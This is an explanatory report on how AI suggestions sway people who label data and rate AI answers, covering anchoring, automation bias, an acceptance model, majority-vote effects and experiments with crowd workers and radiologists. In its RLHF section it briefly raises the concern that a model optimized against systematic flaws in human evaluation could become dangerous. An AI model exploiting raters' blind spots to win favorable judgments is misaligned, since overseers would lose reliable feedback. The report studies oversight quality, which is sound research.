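# How AI suggestions influence the people who label data and evaluate AI systems

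## How people label data and judge AI answers with AI help

Data labeling, or annotation, means attaching human judgments to data so that developers can use it to train AI systems or measure their performance. The people who do this work may be called annotators, labelers or evaluators in their contracts; *rater* here means any of them. Many are crowd workers, who take small paid tasks through online platforms. Others are long-term contractors, or specialists such as radiologists. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a study hosted on the website of the labeling company Scale AI, estimates that the industry supported earning opportunities for nearly 200,000 people in the United States in 2024. Of the American annotators in its survey, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree.

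Raters now often start with more than the raw item. Their screen may also show an AI system's proposed label, draft, list of errors or verdict. In this report, a *suggestion* is any label, score or verdict from an AI system that a rater sees before deciding, and the *assistant* is the system that helps the rater. Developers pay raters for human judgment, so it matters how much the assistant changes their decisions.

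### What raters produce

The simplest kind of label assigns an item to a class, such as marking a forum comment as abusive or not. Oxford Economics gives examples of other tasks, such as tagging the sentiment of a text, tracking objects through a video, marking a siren or a laugh in a recording and flagging spikes in heart-rate data. When the item is the output of a language model, the kind of system that generates text for chatbots, a single label rarely captures enough. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual methods for evaluating such text, scoring scales and pairwise comparison, in which the rater picks the better of two answers. Raters may also look for individual errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors write critiques of code written by ChatGPT, which took a median of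 about fifty minutes per item. Contractors from the same pool then scored the critiques from 1 to 7 on points such as whether they left out a severe problem.

Developers use these labels and judgments mainly to train and evaluate models. In training, they adjust a model until its output matches the raters' judgments. In evaluation, they compare a model's output with labels they have held back, or ask raters to judge the output directly. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, collected 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology and found one further purpose, measuring how well people do a task so that a model's score can be compared with theirs.

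*Gold labels* are the labels treated as correct when training or scoring a model. A model trained on a wrong gold label learns the mistake. In evaluation, a wrong gold label lowers the score of a model that answers correctly, and it hides the error of a model that makes the same mistake as the rater.

AI systems now do some of the judging themselves. Mei and colleagues found that 61% of the 2023 conference papers on generating long texts used human evaluation, compared with 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Evaluation by language models appeared to rise over the same period. When AI systems do the judging, researchers also use human judgments to check how well they do it.

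### From a preference to a trained model

Choices between two answers are especially important because developers use them to make chatbots more helpful and truthful, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that can already produce text generates two answers to a prompt, and a rater chooses the better one, weighing tone and possible harm as well as accuracy.

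Developers collect many such choices and fit a *reward model* to them. This is a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, sets out the standard version, which rests on an older statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A gets the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

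P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. They then train the original language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, typically with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) outlines.

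The formula does not distinguish a choice that a rater reached alone from one that followed an assistant's suggestion. If an assistant tends to favor long answers and raters go along with it, the reward model will learn to score long answers highly, and the language model will learn to write them. McAleese and colleagues warn that strong optimization against systematic flaws in human evaluation could produce a dangerous model. The same worry led them to give raters an assistant, because they expect even experienced experts to miss errors in answers as models improve.

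### The forms of AI help

The more ordinary reason for using AI help is to save money and time. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that good preference data is expensive and slow to collect. Simpler labels also take considerable money and time to collect in large numbers. In a video-labeling experiment with 180 sessions, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that AI suggestions cut the mean time per session by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds.

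The most familiar form of help is the pre-filled label. In *pre-annotation*, as Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Bias in the Loop*, an AI system suggests labels for thousands of items and people review and correct them. Platforms that support this include Label Studio, Prodigy, Doccano and LabelLLM, according to *CALICO* (2026), a paper about an annotation tool. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) reports that in the dominant arrangement, a language model labels every item and people review only those selected by its confidence score.

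An assistant can also supply a draft for the rater to edit. In medical imaging, it may outline the liver on a scan for a radiologist to correct. McAleese and colleagues gave some contractors a critique written by the assistant CriticGPT. The contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added their own.

A critique can also serve as advice when the assistant only points out possible flaws and leaves the final judgment to the rater. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) uses the term *rater assistance* for an AI system that critiques an output or automates parts of the rating. A critique still steers the rater's attention, and it can be wrong. CriticGPT, for example, sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

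The assistant can go further and give a verdict, declaring an answer correct or incorrect, perhaps with a number for its confidence. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the collection of a large set of preferences for reward models. For questions with an objective answer, a language model judged each response correct or incorrect ahead of time, so that the raters no longer had to query a chatbot themselves. They still generally read the response, and they could also consult search engines and the leading chatbots of the day.

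At the other end, an assistant may retrieve evidence, such as a passage from a reference work, without giving its own conclusion. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats this as a distinct kind of help. The rater has to read the evidence and draw a conclusion, whereas a pre-filled label stands unless the rater objects.

Raters sometimes paste the task into their own chatbot without the developer's knowledge. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of the 100 surveyed researchers with relevant experience had seen signs of this in their data.

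### How common AI-assisted labeling is

One of the few proper counts of AI-assisted labeling comes from medical imaging. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 public collections of abdominal scans that researchers use to train and test AI systems. It reports that 35% have AI-assisted labels, where experts refine what a model has drawn, and 60% were labeled fully by hand. Its dataset-by-dataset list gives a slightly higher figure for AI-assisted labels, 17 of the 45. AI assistance has become more common recently, as 5 of the 28 datasets dated 2022 or earlier combined AI and expert labeling, compared with 12 of the 17 dated 2023 to 2025.

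Tracing organs slice by slice is unusually tedious, and models have become good at it, so these figures may well overstate how common the practice is elsewhere. Nobody has a reliable number for machine learning as a whole. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that conference checklists for authors mostly take yes-or-no answers, which makes a mixture of human and AI labeling hard to identify. Even careful readers struggle to work out afterwards how a dataset was labeled. When the team rechecked 100 expert judgments about dataset papers, 26% were wrong despite earlier quality control, and in many of those cases the expert had mistaken human annotations for a model's.

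### One comment, labeled blind and then reviewed

A rater might have to mark the forum comment "Nobody who writes like this should be allowed to vote" as abusive or not abusive.

In blind labeling, the rater sees the comment, a set of guidelines and two buttons, neither of them preselected. The comment is contemptuous but could be read as a tired joke about spelling. The rater checks what the guidelines say about insults and presses "not abusive". This is a *blind label*, one from a rater who has seen no AI suggestion for that item. Projects often ask several people to label each item. For its comparison labels, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) had five raters label each text independently and kept a label if at least three chose it.

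If a classifier labels the comment first, the rater opens the same page and finds "abusive" already highlighted. The comment and the guidelines are the same, but the rater now asks whether the highlighted answer is wrong enough to change, rather than how to label the comment. Beck and colleagues name two possible errors. A rater may *undercorrect* by leaving a wrong suggestion in place, or *overcorrect* by changing a suggestion that was right.

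Suppose the rater hesitates, then keeps the suggested label, "abusive". The dataset records only the label, not why the rater kept it. The rater might have chosen it without the suggestion. The suggestion might have drawn attention to a line in the guidelines that the rater would otherwise have missed, in which case it helped. Or the rater might have correctly chosen "not abusive" alone, but deferred to the suggestion. Nobody can tell from the label which of these happened, and researchers can't find out by retesting the rater, because the same person can't judge the same comment for the first time twice. They therefore compare groups of raters who see suggestions with groups who don't.

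### Anchoring, defaults and automation bias

Several psychological effects could have influenced the rater in the example. One is *anchoring*, the pull of a judgment towards a value seen beforehand. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries among the members of the United Nations. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their estimate. The group that started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and the group that started from 65 gave 45%, even though everyone had watched the wheel produce the numbers by chance. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

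People can also anchor on a number they work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward by much too little.

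The wheel-of-fortune experiment is limited in how far it applies to labelling, because the wheel gave no information about the United Nations, while a decent classifier does give information about abuse. A rater who moves towards a suggestion that is right nine times in ten may be making sensible use of it, so a shift in the labels does not by itself prove damage. The shift must be compared with how often the assistant is right. *Over-reliance* means doing worse with the assistant than without it on items where the assistant is wrong. *Under-reliance* means still answering wrongly on items where the assistant is right.

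The *default effect* is the tendency to leave a preselected option in place. People can show it without having an opinion about the option or trusting whoever chose it. If "abusive" is already selected, a labeler may be able to agree without doing anything but has to click to disagree. After four hundred comments, the labeler has reason to skip the extra click.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. A rater with this bias accepts a label because a capable system produced it. The opposite is algorithm aversion, a distrust of machine advice. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that this distrust grows after people see an algorithm err, even if the algorithm does better than people overall.

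Anchoring, automation bias and the default effect occur together in ordinary labeling, but the experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* partly separates them. One condition listed labels under the words "Suggested tags", another listed them under "Suggested tags from AI", and a further condition highlighted the suggested labels directly in the form. If raters shift towards the labels in the plain list, anchoring is the most likely explanation, because no option is preselected and the page does not mention AI. Any additional shift when the AI is named is probably due to automation bias, and any additional shift when the labels are highlighted is probably due to the default effect. The separation is imperfect because raters may well guess that an unexplained list of tags came from AI.

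The effects described so far come from the assistant. Raters who judge chatbot answers can also be influenced by the answer itself, which may be fluent, confident and wrong. A rater who prefers such an answer without any help has misjudged the model being evaluated, and removing the assistant would not prevent that mistake. Over-reliance on an assistant is a problem with how the rater and the assistant work together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes it as the risk that a rater who is "spoon-fed" the answer with a persuasive explanation will always defer. Both influences can favor the same wrong answer. McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in their study from the same starting checkpoint, so CriticGPT could miss the same errors that ChatGPT made.

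## How a suggested label changes the label people choose

A suggestion can change a label only if the rater would otherwise have chosen a different one. If nine raters in ten would mark a comment as abusive without help, suggesting "abusive" can change at most one label in ten. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) compared the labels people chose with and without a suggestion for four sets of images, and used the results to work out a formula for how people respond to a suggested label.

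### The acceptance model

Let p be the share of blind raters who would choose a particular label for an image. Now suppose an assistant suggests that label to a similar group of raters. Those who would have chosen it anyway still choose it. The others make up 1 − p of the group, and some fraction of them, δ, go along with the suggestion. The probability that a rater who sees the suggestion ends up choosing it is then

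A = p + δ(1 − p) = δ + (1 − δ)p

The *anchoring strength* δ is the fraction of cases in which raters accept the suggestion when they would otherwise have chosen another label. It ranges from 0, where the suggestion has no effect, to 1, where everyone accepts it. Schmarje and colleagues write 0.99 instead of the 1 in the brackets because they expect a few raters to reject even the most obvious suggestion, but the difference is too small to matter here.

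They attribute the pull to the default effect, but δ alone cannot show why a rater went along with a suggestion.

In the model, raters who reject the suggestion choose among the remaining labels in the same proportions as blind raters. Suppose that 45% of blind raters call a blurry speck in a seawater sample a copepod (a tiny crustacean), 40% call it a shrimp and 15% call it something else. If the assistant suggests "shrimp" for the same speck and δ is 0.4, then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of raters choose "shrimp", 27% choose "copepod" and 9% choose something else, so "shrimp" replaces "copepod" as the most common label.

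The size of the shift is A − p, which equals δ(1 − p). If δ is 0.4, a suggestion that 90% of raters would have chosen anyway gains 4 percentage points, while one that only 10% would have chosen gains 36. Suggestions that few raters would have chosen on their own therefore change the labels most, at least as long as raters find them believable.

### How strong the pull was for four sets of images

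The measurements come from a small user study in an earlier paper by the same group, *A data-centric approach for improving ambiguous labels with combined semi-supervised classification* (2021). The study had six participants, some of them experts in the subject and some hired by the hour, and assigned three of them to each set of images. They labeled the images three times with suggestions and three times without.

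| Images | What the raters judged | δ | Chose the label blind | Chose it when suggested | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Which everyday animal or vehicle a tiny photo shows | 9.7% | 73.8% | 78.6% | 4.9 |
| Turkey | Whether a turkey is injured | 21.6% | 73.3% | 78.0% | 4.8 |
| Mice Bone | Whether structures in mouse bone have similar orientations | 36.4% | 73.2% | 85.0% | 11.8 |
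| Plankton | Which of ten classes a particle belongs to | 57.8% | 86.2% | 91.9% | 5.7 |

The plankton raters had by far the highest δ, yet suggesting a label increased how often they chose it by less than half as much as in the mouse-bone images. Most of the assistant's plankton suggestions were labels that people would have chosen anyway, so few raters were left whose choice could change. The overall shift can therefore be small even when raters have a strong tendency to accept suggestions, and that tendency would become visible if the assistant got worse.

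With the averages from the table, the formula predicts rises of about 3, 6, 10 and 8 points, from top to bottom. Each is within two and a half points of the measured rise, which is decent for a model with one adjustable number. In a stricter check, Schmarje and colleagues simulated the raters' choices and compared them with the real ones. The two differed for 2.0% to 4.8% of the choices, compared with 5.0% to 10.6% when the simulation assumed that suggestions had no effect. The improvement was small for the turkey images. A more complicated version of the model, with a second pull towards the most popular label, did slightly better on two of the four sets.

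It is less clear why δ is six times as high for plankton as for everyday objects. The researchers suggest that people accept a less likely label more readily when the image is poor. Each set had only three raters, so some of the difference could also be due to who they were.

Suggestions biased the raters in *A data-centric approach for improving ambiguous labels with combined semi-supervised classification*, but they could also make labeling faster and more consistent. One plankton rater needed 51 minutes without suggestions and 13 with them, and also became more consistent from one repetition to the next. However, one of the mouse-bone raters became slightly slower and less consistent with plain class suggestions.

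### What a suggestion does to a majority vote

A rise of a few points per rater can matter even when several people label each item. Projects take a majority vote to keep one person's mistake out of the dataset. This works well when raters make different mistakes, but raters who have all seen the same suggestion are more likely to make the same one, and then the vote can fail to remove it.

Suppose five raters judge an image, and the project keeps a label if at least three of them choose it. Without seeing a suggested label, each rater independently chooses "injured" with probability 0.4. There are ten ways to pick three raters out of five, so the chance that exactly three choose it is 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6², or 23%. The chance is 8% for exactly four and 1% for all five, so the project keeps "injured" 32% of the time.

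Now the assistant suggests "injured" to all five raters, and δ is 0.4, so each rater chooses it with probability 0.64. The chances of exactly three, four and five votes become 34%, 30% and 11%, so the label wins the vote and enters the dataset 75% of the time, even though most blind raters would have rejected it. Even with δ at 0.1, close to the lowest measured value, its chance of winning rises from 32% to 43%.

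Hiring more raters widens the gap. With 25 blind raters, "injured" would win a majority only 15% of the time, but with 25 raters who have all seen the suggestion and a δ of 0.4, it would win 93% of the time. This is because a larger group more faithfully reflects the underlying rate, which is 40% for blind raters and 64% for those who have seen the suggestion. A project manager who looked only at the votes would see a comfortable majority and have no reason to suspect a problem.

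The formula also shows when a suggested label should win a majority. At a δ of 0.4, A exceeds one half once p exceeds one sixth, so a label that more than one in six blind raters would choose should win the vote when suggested. If δ is above 0.5, as it was for plankton, any suggested label should win a majority, however few blind raters would choose it.

That last result is hard to believe if taken literally, since people presumably won't label a photograph of a cat as a truck just because that label is suggested. In a trial by Schmarje and colleagues, one of the researchers labeled images with suggestions that no blind rater had chosen, and accepted none of them outside the plankton set. This is weak evidence, because that person knew about the effect and knew that the suggestions were bad. Still, it is a reason to trust the formula mainly for plausible suggestions, which are the kind a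 good assistant makes even when it is wrong.

### Crowd workers labeling conversations with GPT-4's help

The arithmetic assumes that every rater responds the same way, and the image study involved only a few people. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* describes a much larger experiment, with 410 crowd workers and over 7,000 annotations, on a more subjective task.

The workers read 200 quotes from small group conversations in New York in 2022 about COVID-19 and vaccination. For each quote, they ticked any of 20 themes that applied, such as getting vaccinated in the hope that life would return to normal, or mistrusting the vaccine. Most workers received 20 quotes, and five different workers labeled each quote in every version of the experiment. One group saw no suggested labels. Three other groups each saw GPT-4's labels in a different format, which was a plain list, a list credited to AI, or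 highlights in the form. The researchers also repeated the plain-list version with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and, separately, with GPT-4's labels on a second set of quotes from conversations in Boston.

The main measure was overlap, the share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of the five workers also gave. It was 40% among workers who didn't see GPT-4's labels and between 81% and 87% among those who did, depending on how the page displayed them. The relative difference is larger when all five workers must agree, with an overlap of 8% for workers who didn't see the labels and 28% to 38% for those who did. Llama's suggestions had a somewhat weaker effect, with a majority overlap of 65%.

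Even the least effective display raised the overlap from 40% to 81%, so naming the AI and highlighting its labels could together have added at most six points. Most of the increase came from simply showing people a list of labels. This fits anchoring better than automation bias or the default effect, although a list can also remind workers of a theme they had overlooked. The display had more effect on unanimity, with all five workers agreeing most often when the labels were already highlighted.

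Workers who saw suggestions took longer than those who didn't, although the researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time. Workers without suggestions took an average of 54 seconds per quote, against 66 to 79 seconds for those who saw GPT-4's labels and 91 seconds for those who saw Llama's. Part of the difference may be because workers with suggestions had more to read and also had to say how helpful the suggestions were.

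Workers who saw suggestions for the New York quotes reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of both the task and the community. On average, they rated the suggestions between "somewhat" and "overall" helpful and accurate. The researchers had mixed in test questions that earlier workers had answered almost unanimously, and the share of wrong answers to these did not change significantly. So the suggestions did not stop people from paying basic attention. They raised confidence without measurably improving understanding, although a few easy questions were unlikely to reveal a subtle improvement.

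A change of this size can alter what someone learns from the data. When workers labeled blind, the majority found only four quotes in which a speaker based a decision about vaccination on data, the fewest for any of the three personal motivations in the list. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, the count rose to 19 and the theme tied for second place. A health department planning a campaign could reasonably decide to publish more statistics if it saw the second count, but not if it saw only the first.

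### The same model, scored against two sets of labels

The researchers then used the workers' majority labels as gold labels to score the models. Their measure was F1, which combines two proportions. *Precision* is the share of the model's labels that also appear among the gold labels. *Recall* is the share of the gold labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

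F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Suppose the gold labels assign a theme to 20 quotes and the model assigns it to 25, with 10 in common. Precision is 10/25, recall is 10/20, and F1 is 0.44. If raters then review the model's labels and accept eight more of them, the gold labels cover 28 quotes, 18 of them shared with the model. F1 rises to 0.68, even though the model's output hasn't changed.

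In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 themes was .47 when scored against blind labels and .79 when scored against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from .44 to .79 when the labels came from workers who had seen Llama's suggestions. A developer with only the assisted labels would have thought both models far better at the task than the blind labels indicated.

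The average hides large differences between themes. GPT-4's F1 rose from .28 to .82 for the theme about trust in community organizations but stayed at .81 for the one about life after the pandemic. Workers who saw no suggestions already agreed with GPT-4 fairly well on the second theme, and, as with the plankton images, a suggestion changes little when raters would have chosen the same label anyway.

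### Experts, and the same raters twice

Suggested labels can sway even experts. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators labeled documents with and without suggestions from a language model. Their average agreement with the model was 43.9% without the suggestions and 71.5% with them. The researchers concluded that the experts had become anchored to the model's output.

*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), an older study, found a much smaller effect. Experts marked up texts about diagnostic reasoning, and those with suggestions agreed with the model only slightly more than those without, by about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of experts in which only one had suggestions also agreed with each other as often as pairs in which neither did. If suggestions had strongly changed some experts' judgment, the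 mixed pairs should have agreed less often.

*The LLM Effect* rules out simply concluding from this that real expertise protects people. The two studies used different texts and labels, and the models were several years apart. Suggestions from a modern language model may be harder to dismiss.

These comparisons also often involve different people in each group, so raters who get suggestions may agree more simply because they happen to be more easygoing. *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), a study based in Sweden, avoided this problem by having the same raters work with and without suggestions. The raters labeled English social media comments about the housing market, noting how concerned the writer was, which factors affected affordability, and what the writer thought made matters better or worse. They worked alone in the first round, then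 reviewed a language model's labels on a new set of comments in the second.

Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the raters used labels in different proportions and combinations. The language model's own labels showed no similar change between the two sets of comments, as they should have if the new comments were easier or more alike. Francis and colleagues conclude that the suggestions made the raters' labels converge and eroded the raters' individual perspectives.

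The model's labels are a good check on the comments, but they can't rule out a change in the raters. Everyone worked alone first, so by the second round they had practiced and may have settled into a common way of reading the categories. Giving half of them the suggestions first would have dealt with this. The case that suggestions caused much of the convergence is still strong when combined with the crowd experiment, where separate groups worked with and without suggestions, so practice could not explain the result.

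### When a shift is a mistake

When a task has a right answer, the assistant may be better at finding it than the raters are. An abstract in *Accepted Papers*, a list from the annotation research group SIGANN, describes a search for errors in a dataset of homographs (words that share a spelling but differ in meaning). Google's Gemini 3 Pro found 83.6% of the 271 confirmed errors, and 99.1% of the items it flagged were real errors. Two human experts found 62.4% and 42.8%, and together they found 73.4%. With an assistant this accurate, a high δ would improve the labels.

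The New York conversations are a harder case, because the right label depends partly on what the themes mean. For example, a speaker might have got vaccinated after a doctor went through the risks. One reader will say the speaker based the decision on data, since the doctor presented evidence. Another will say the speaker trusted a doctor, which a different theme covers. If a suggestion leads all five raters to the first reading, it has much the same effect as an extra line in the instructions. That line may or may not match what the people who wrote the themes meant.

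There is some evidence that the two language models interpreted the labels more like each other than like the blind workers. Llama's labels had an average F1 of .62 against GPT-4's, well above either model's score against the blind workers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* suggests that a model and a crowd may attach different concepts to the same label, and gives the theme of health education and support as an example. GPT-4's F1 on that theme was .20 against blind labels and .76 against assisted ones. If so, the assisted workers were no longer measuring quite the same thing as the blind ones.

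Blind labels are not a perfect standard either. Blind workers agreed with one another only weakly or moderately, and anyone choosing from 20 themes will miss some. The instructions were also flawed, because the list printed in the paper uses the same example for two themes, wanting to avoid catching the virus and civic organizations. The example is a sentence about a church that helped someone find childcare, so a worker who relied on it would have needed help applying the first theme. Some of the increase from 4 to 19 quotes about data could therefore be cases that blind workers missed. The community workers who wrote the list had also labeled the conversations, and their labels would have been the natural way to find out which count was closer to what they meant, but the experiment used the blind workers' labels as its standard.

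A shift is easiest to defend when it removes arbitrary disagreement. In the video experiment in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, raters marked when events began and ended and whether they were normal or abnormal. Disagreement about whether a scuffle was abnormal may reflect different opinions about it, while slightly different start times do not. Suggestions made the 18 raters more consistent with one another overall, but the variety in their choice of labels changed only slightly. The researchers think raters used the suggestions mainly as a rough timeline to edit. They do not rule out a subtler effect on the labels themselves, which a pilot of this size could easily miss.

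In other tasks, the project is meant to record disagreement. The NLPerspectives workshop's *Call for Papers* names abuse detection as a task where several points of view may be equally valid. If 40% of raters who see no suggestion find a comment abusive, a suggestion that produces near-unanimity removes information about how people react to the comment. The same can be true of images. Schmarje and colleagues note that in medical diagnosis it can be desirable to know how people would judge a case without a suggestion. They leave the data's users to decide whether a small bias is acceptable. Where it is not, they would use suggestions only if these made the work at least three times as fast, and would then apply the formula in reverse to correct the labels.

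An assistant could plausibly estimate the range of opinion better than five raters do, because five people are a small sample. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which language models estimate a group's collective view more accurately than human annotators, along with limits beyond which human judgment remains essential. This supports asking a model directly how opinion divides. But showing all five raters the same suggested label and then counting their votes would still hide the division.

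When a task is vague, a project can test why suggestions shifted its raters' labels. It can write the assistant's apparent reading of the task into the instructions, for example by stating that a doctor's explanation counts as data, and give them to new raters who don't see the suggestions. If the new raters choose the suggested labels, the earlier raters probably needed a clearer definition. If the new raters still choose other labels, the earlier ones were going along with the assistant for some other reason, and the labels they approved don't represent their own judgment.

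## Why raters miss errors in suggestions

Raters accept a wrong suggestion when they don't notice the error, or when they suspect one but let it stand. To find out why, researchers plant errors in suggestions and vary the conditions of the review. Beck and colleagues did this with 2,784 crowd workers in the United States, who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports.

### A test with planted errors

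Each screen showed one table and a figure "according to the AI", such as a company's indirect emissions in 2020. The worker marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers, not an AI, wrote these suggestions by hand so they could decide which were wrong and in what way. Experts had already worked out the right answers.

Every worker saw ten tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for a random half of the workers and all wrong for the rest. The other seven suggestions were the same for everyone, with four wrong and three right, and only these counted towards the results. The researchers also randomly chose which workers had to enter the right figure after marking a suggestion as incorrect, and which could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, on top of the £1.95 everyone earned.

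Every group worked with suggestions, so the experiment can show what leads raters to catch more or fewer errors, but not how many mistakes they would have made without suggestions.

### The effort of correcting

Workers who had to enter the right figure marked fewer suggestions as incorrect and missed more errors. Survey researchers know this behavior well from some respondents, who give whichever answer spares them follow-up questions.

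Accuracy did not drop, however. The same workers also made fewer needless corrections to suggestions that were right, and they handled 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% among workers who only had to mark the errors. That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the workers. The extra effort seems to have made people less willing to object in general, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. It may also have led some of them to check the table for the right figure and find that the suggestion was correct.

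The balance would be different with a more accurate assistant. If nine suggestions in ten are right, raters have far more chances to change a correct suggestion than to miss an error. The same reluctance to object could then raise overall accuracy while causing raters to miss more of the assistant's errors.

### Errors that are hard to check

Whether workers caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on the effort of correcting it. They caught 82% of the errors where the suggestion had the wrong digits, which anyone can see by comparing two numbers. They caught about 77% when the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% when they had to understand the rules for what counts, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company.

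Workers' own misunderstandings, rather than deference to the AI, probably explain some of the missed rule errors behind the 31%. In another table in the experiment, the suggested figure for the phone company BlackBerry was right, but only 21% of workers accepted it. To see that it was right, they had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Anyone who went along with the AI when unsure would have answered correctly, so most workers apparently relied on a mistaken understanding of their own.

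Errors of omission are also hard to check, because nothing shows the rater where to look. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to decide whether a cloudy image contained a perfect letter T among L-like shapes. A simulated assistant drew a box around any T it had supposedly found. Workers could check a mistaken box by looking inside it, but to catch a missed T they had to search the whole image.

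When the assistant was right on 70% of the images, workers answered correctly on 94% of the images with a false box but only 66% of those with an unmarked T. A separate group that saw no boxes found about 74% of the Ts. The workers with boxes did worse than this group on the unmarked Ts, even though they came from a pool with a better record. Raters who review a list of suggested themes or software bugs have a similar problem, because they can see a false entry on the screen but not a missing one.

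In eye-tracking research by Jessie Gommers and others, covered in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas the AI had flagged and less at the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately overall. Focusing on flagged areas is efficient as long as the AI flags the right ones.

### Trust in the source and attitudes to AI

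Beck and colleagues borrow a theory from research on people who check one another's coding of survey answers. It holds that reviewers are more willing to accept a suggestion from a source that seems competent. Reviewers also expect a system to follow some logic, so they may assume an odd answer has a reason behind it. The experiment did not test the second idea, but it measured how workers felt about AI.

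The researchers surveyed participants about AI and automation a week before the task, which looked like an unrelated job. Those with more favorable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Skeptics made more needless corrections, but the additional errors they caught more than made up for these. The pattern remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

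Only 1,230 of the 2,784 workers (44%) took the survey. The others performed much like respondents with favorable attitudes, which suggests that an ordinary crowd may contain fewer careful skeptics. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so skepticism may be more common among people who check carefully for other reasons.

Other studies also link trust to missed errors, but they measured trust afterwards. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who accepted biased advice more freely also found it more helpful and were more willing to trust AI in health care. Matzen and colleagues studied people whose assistant was right half the time. Those who later overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images where it had been wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. Trust may have made people careless, but people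 who miss an assistant's errors will also think it made few.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten residents, doctors still training in radiology, why they changed their classifications of mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. The residents first classified the images without help. Four weeks later, they saw the same images again, along with their earlier answers and the AI's output, and changed their classification in 216 of 2,230 readings. For 37% of the changes, they said the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and for 32%, they said they trusted the AI over their own judgment. The reasons for the remaining changes were unclear. About 61% of the changes brought the residents closer to the expert classification, and 37% took them further from it.

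Residents were much more likely to change answers they had doubted, changing 27% of the classifications they had rated two out of five for confidence and 3.6% of those they had rated five. In another 325 readings, they kept the classification but changed their confidence in it, usually upward, and they cited trust in the AI as the reason in 83% of these readings. No group reread the images without AI, so some of these changes could have come from seeing the images a second time.

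### Bonuses, early errors and time pressure

The bonus for accuracy in the emissions experiment had no clear effect, though it should have helped if workers were missing errors because they didn't care enough. The bonus was small, and only one worker in ten could win it, so a larger payment might have improved accuracy. But paying more can't help someone who doesn't understand the rules, and most workers seem to have been trying already.

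Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start made no clear difference either. This is surprising, because *Check the box!*, a paper on automated hiring, cites earlier research in which people who saw system errors during training checked more carefully afterwards. The emissions task was short, though, and workers who didn't notice the early errors had no reason to become suspicious.

The timing data also suggest that many errors went unnoticed. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones. Those who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors in the adjusted analysis but made more needless corrections. The workers chose their own pace, so this doesn't show what would happen under a deadline. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rastogi and others in which people anchored more strongly on AI advice when they had less time to decide. Raters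 who earn a fixed amount per item may hurry even without a deadline.

### What happens when experts see wrong suggestions

Crowd workers often know little about the subject, so experts might do better. The best-known test of this is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

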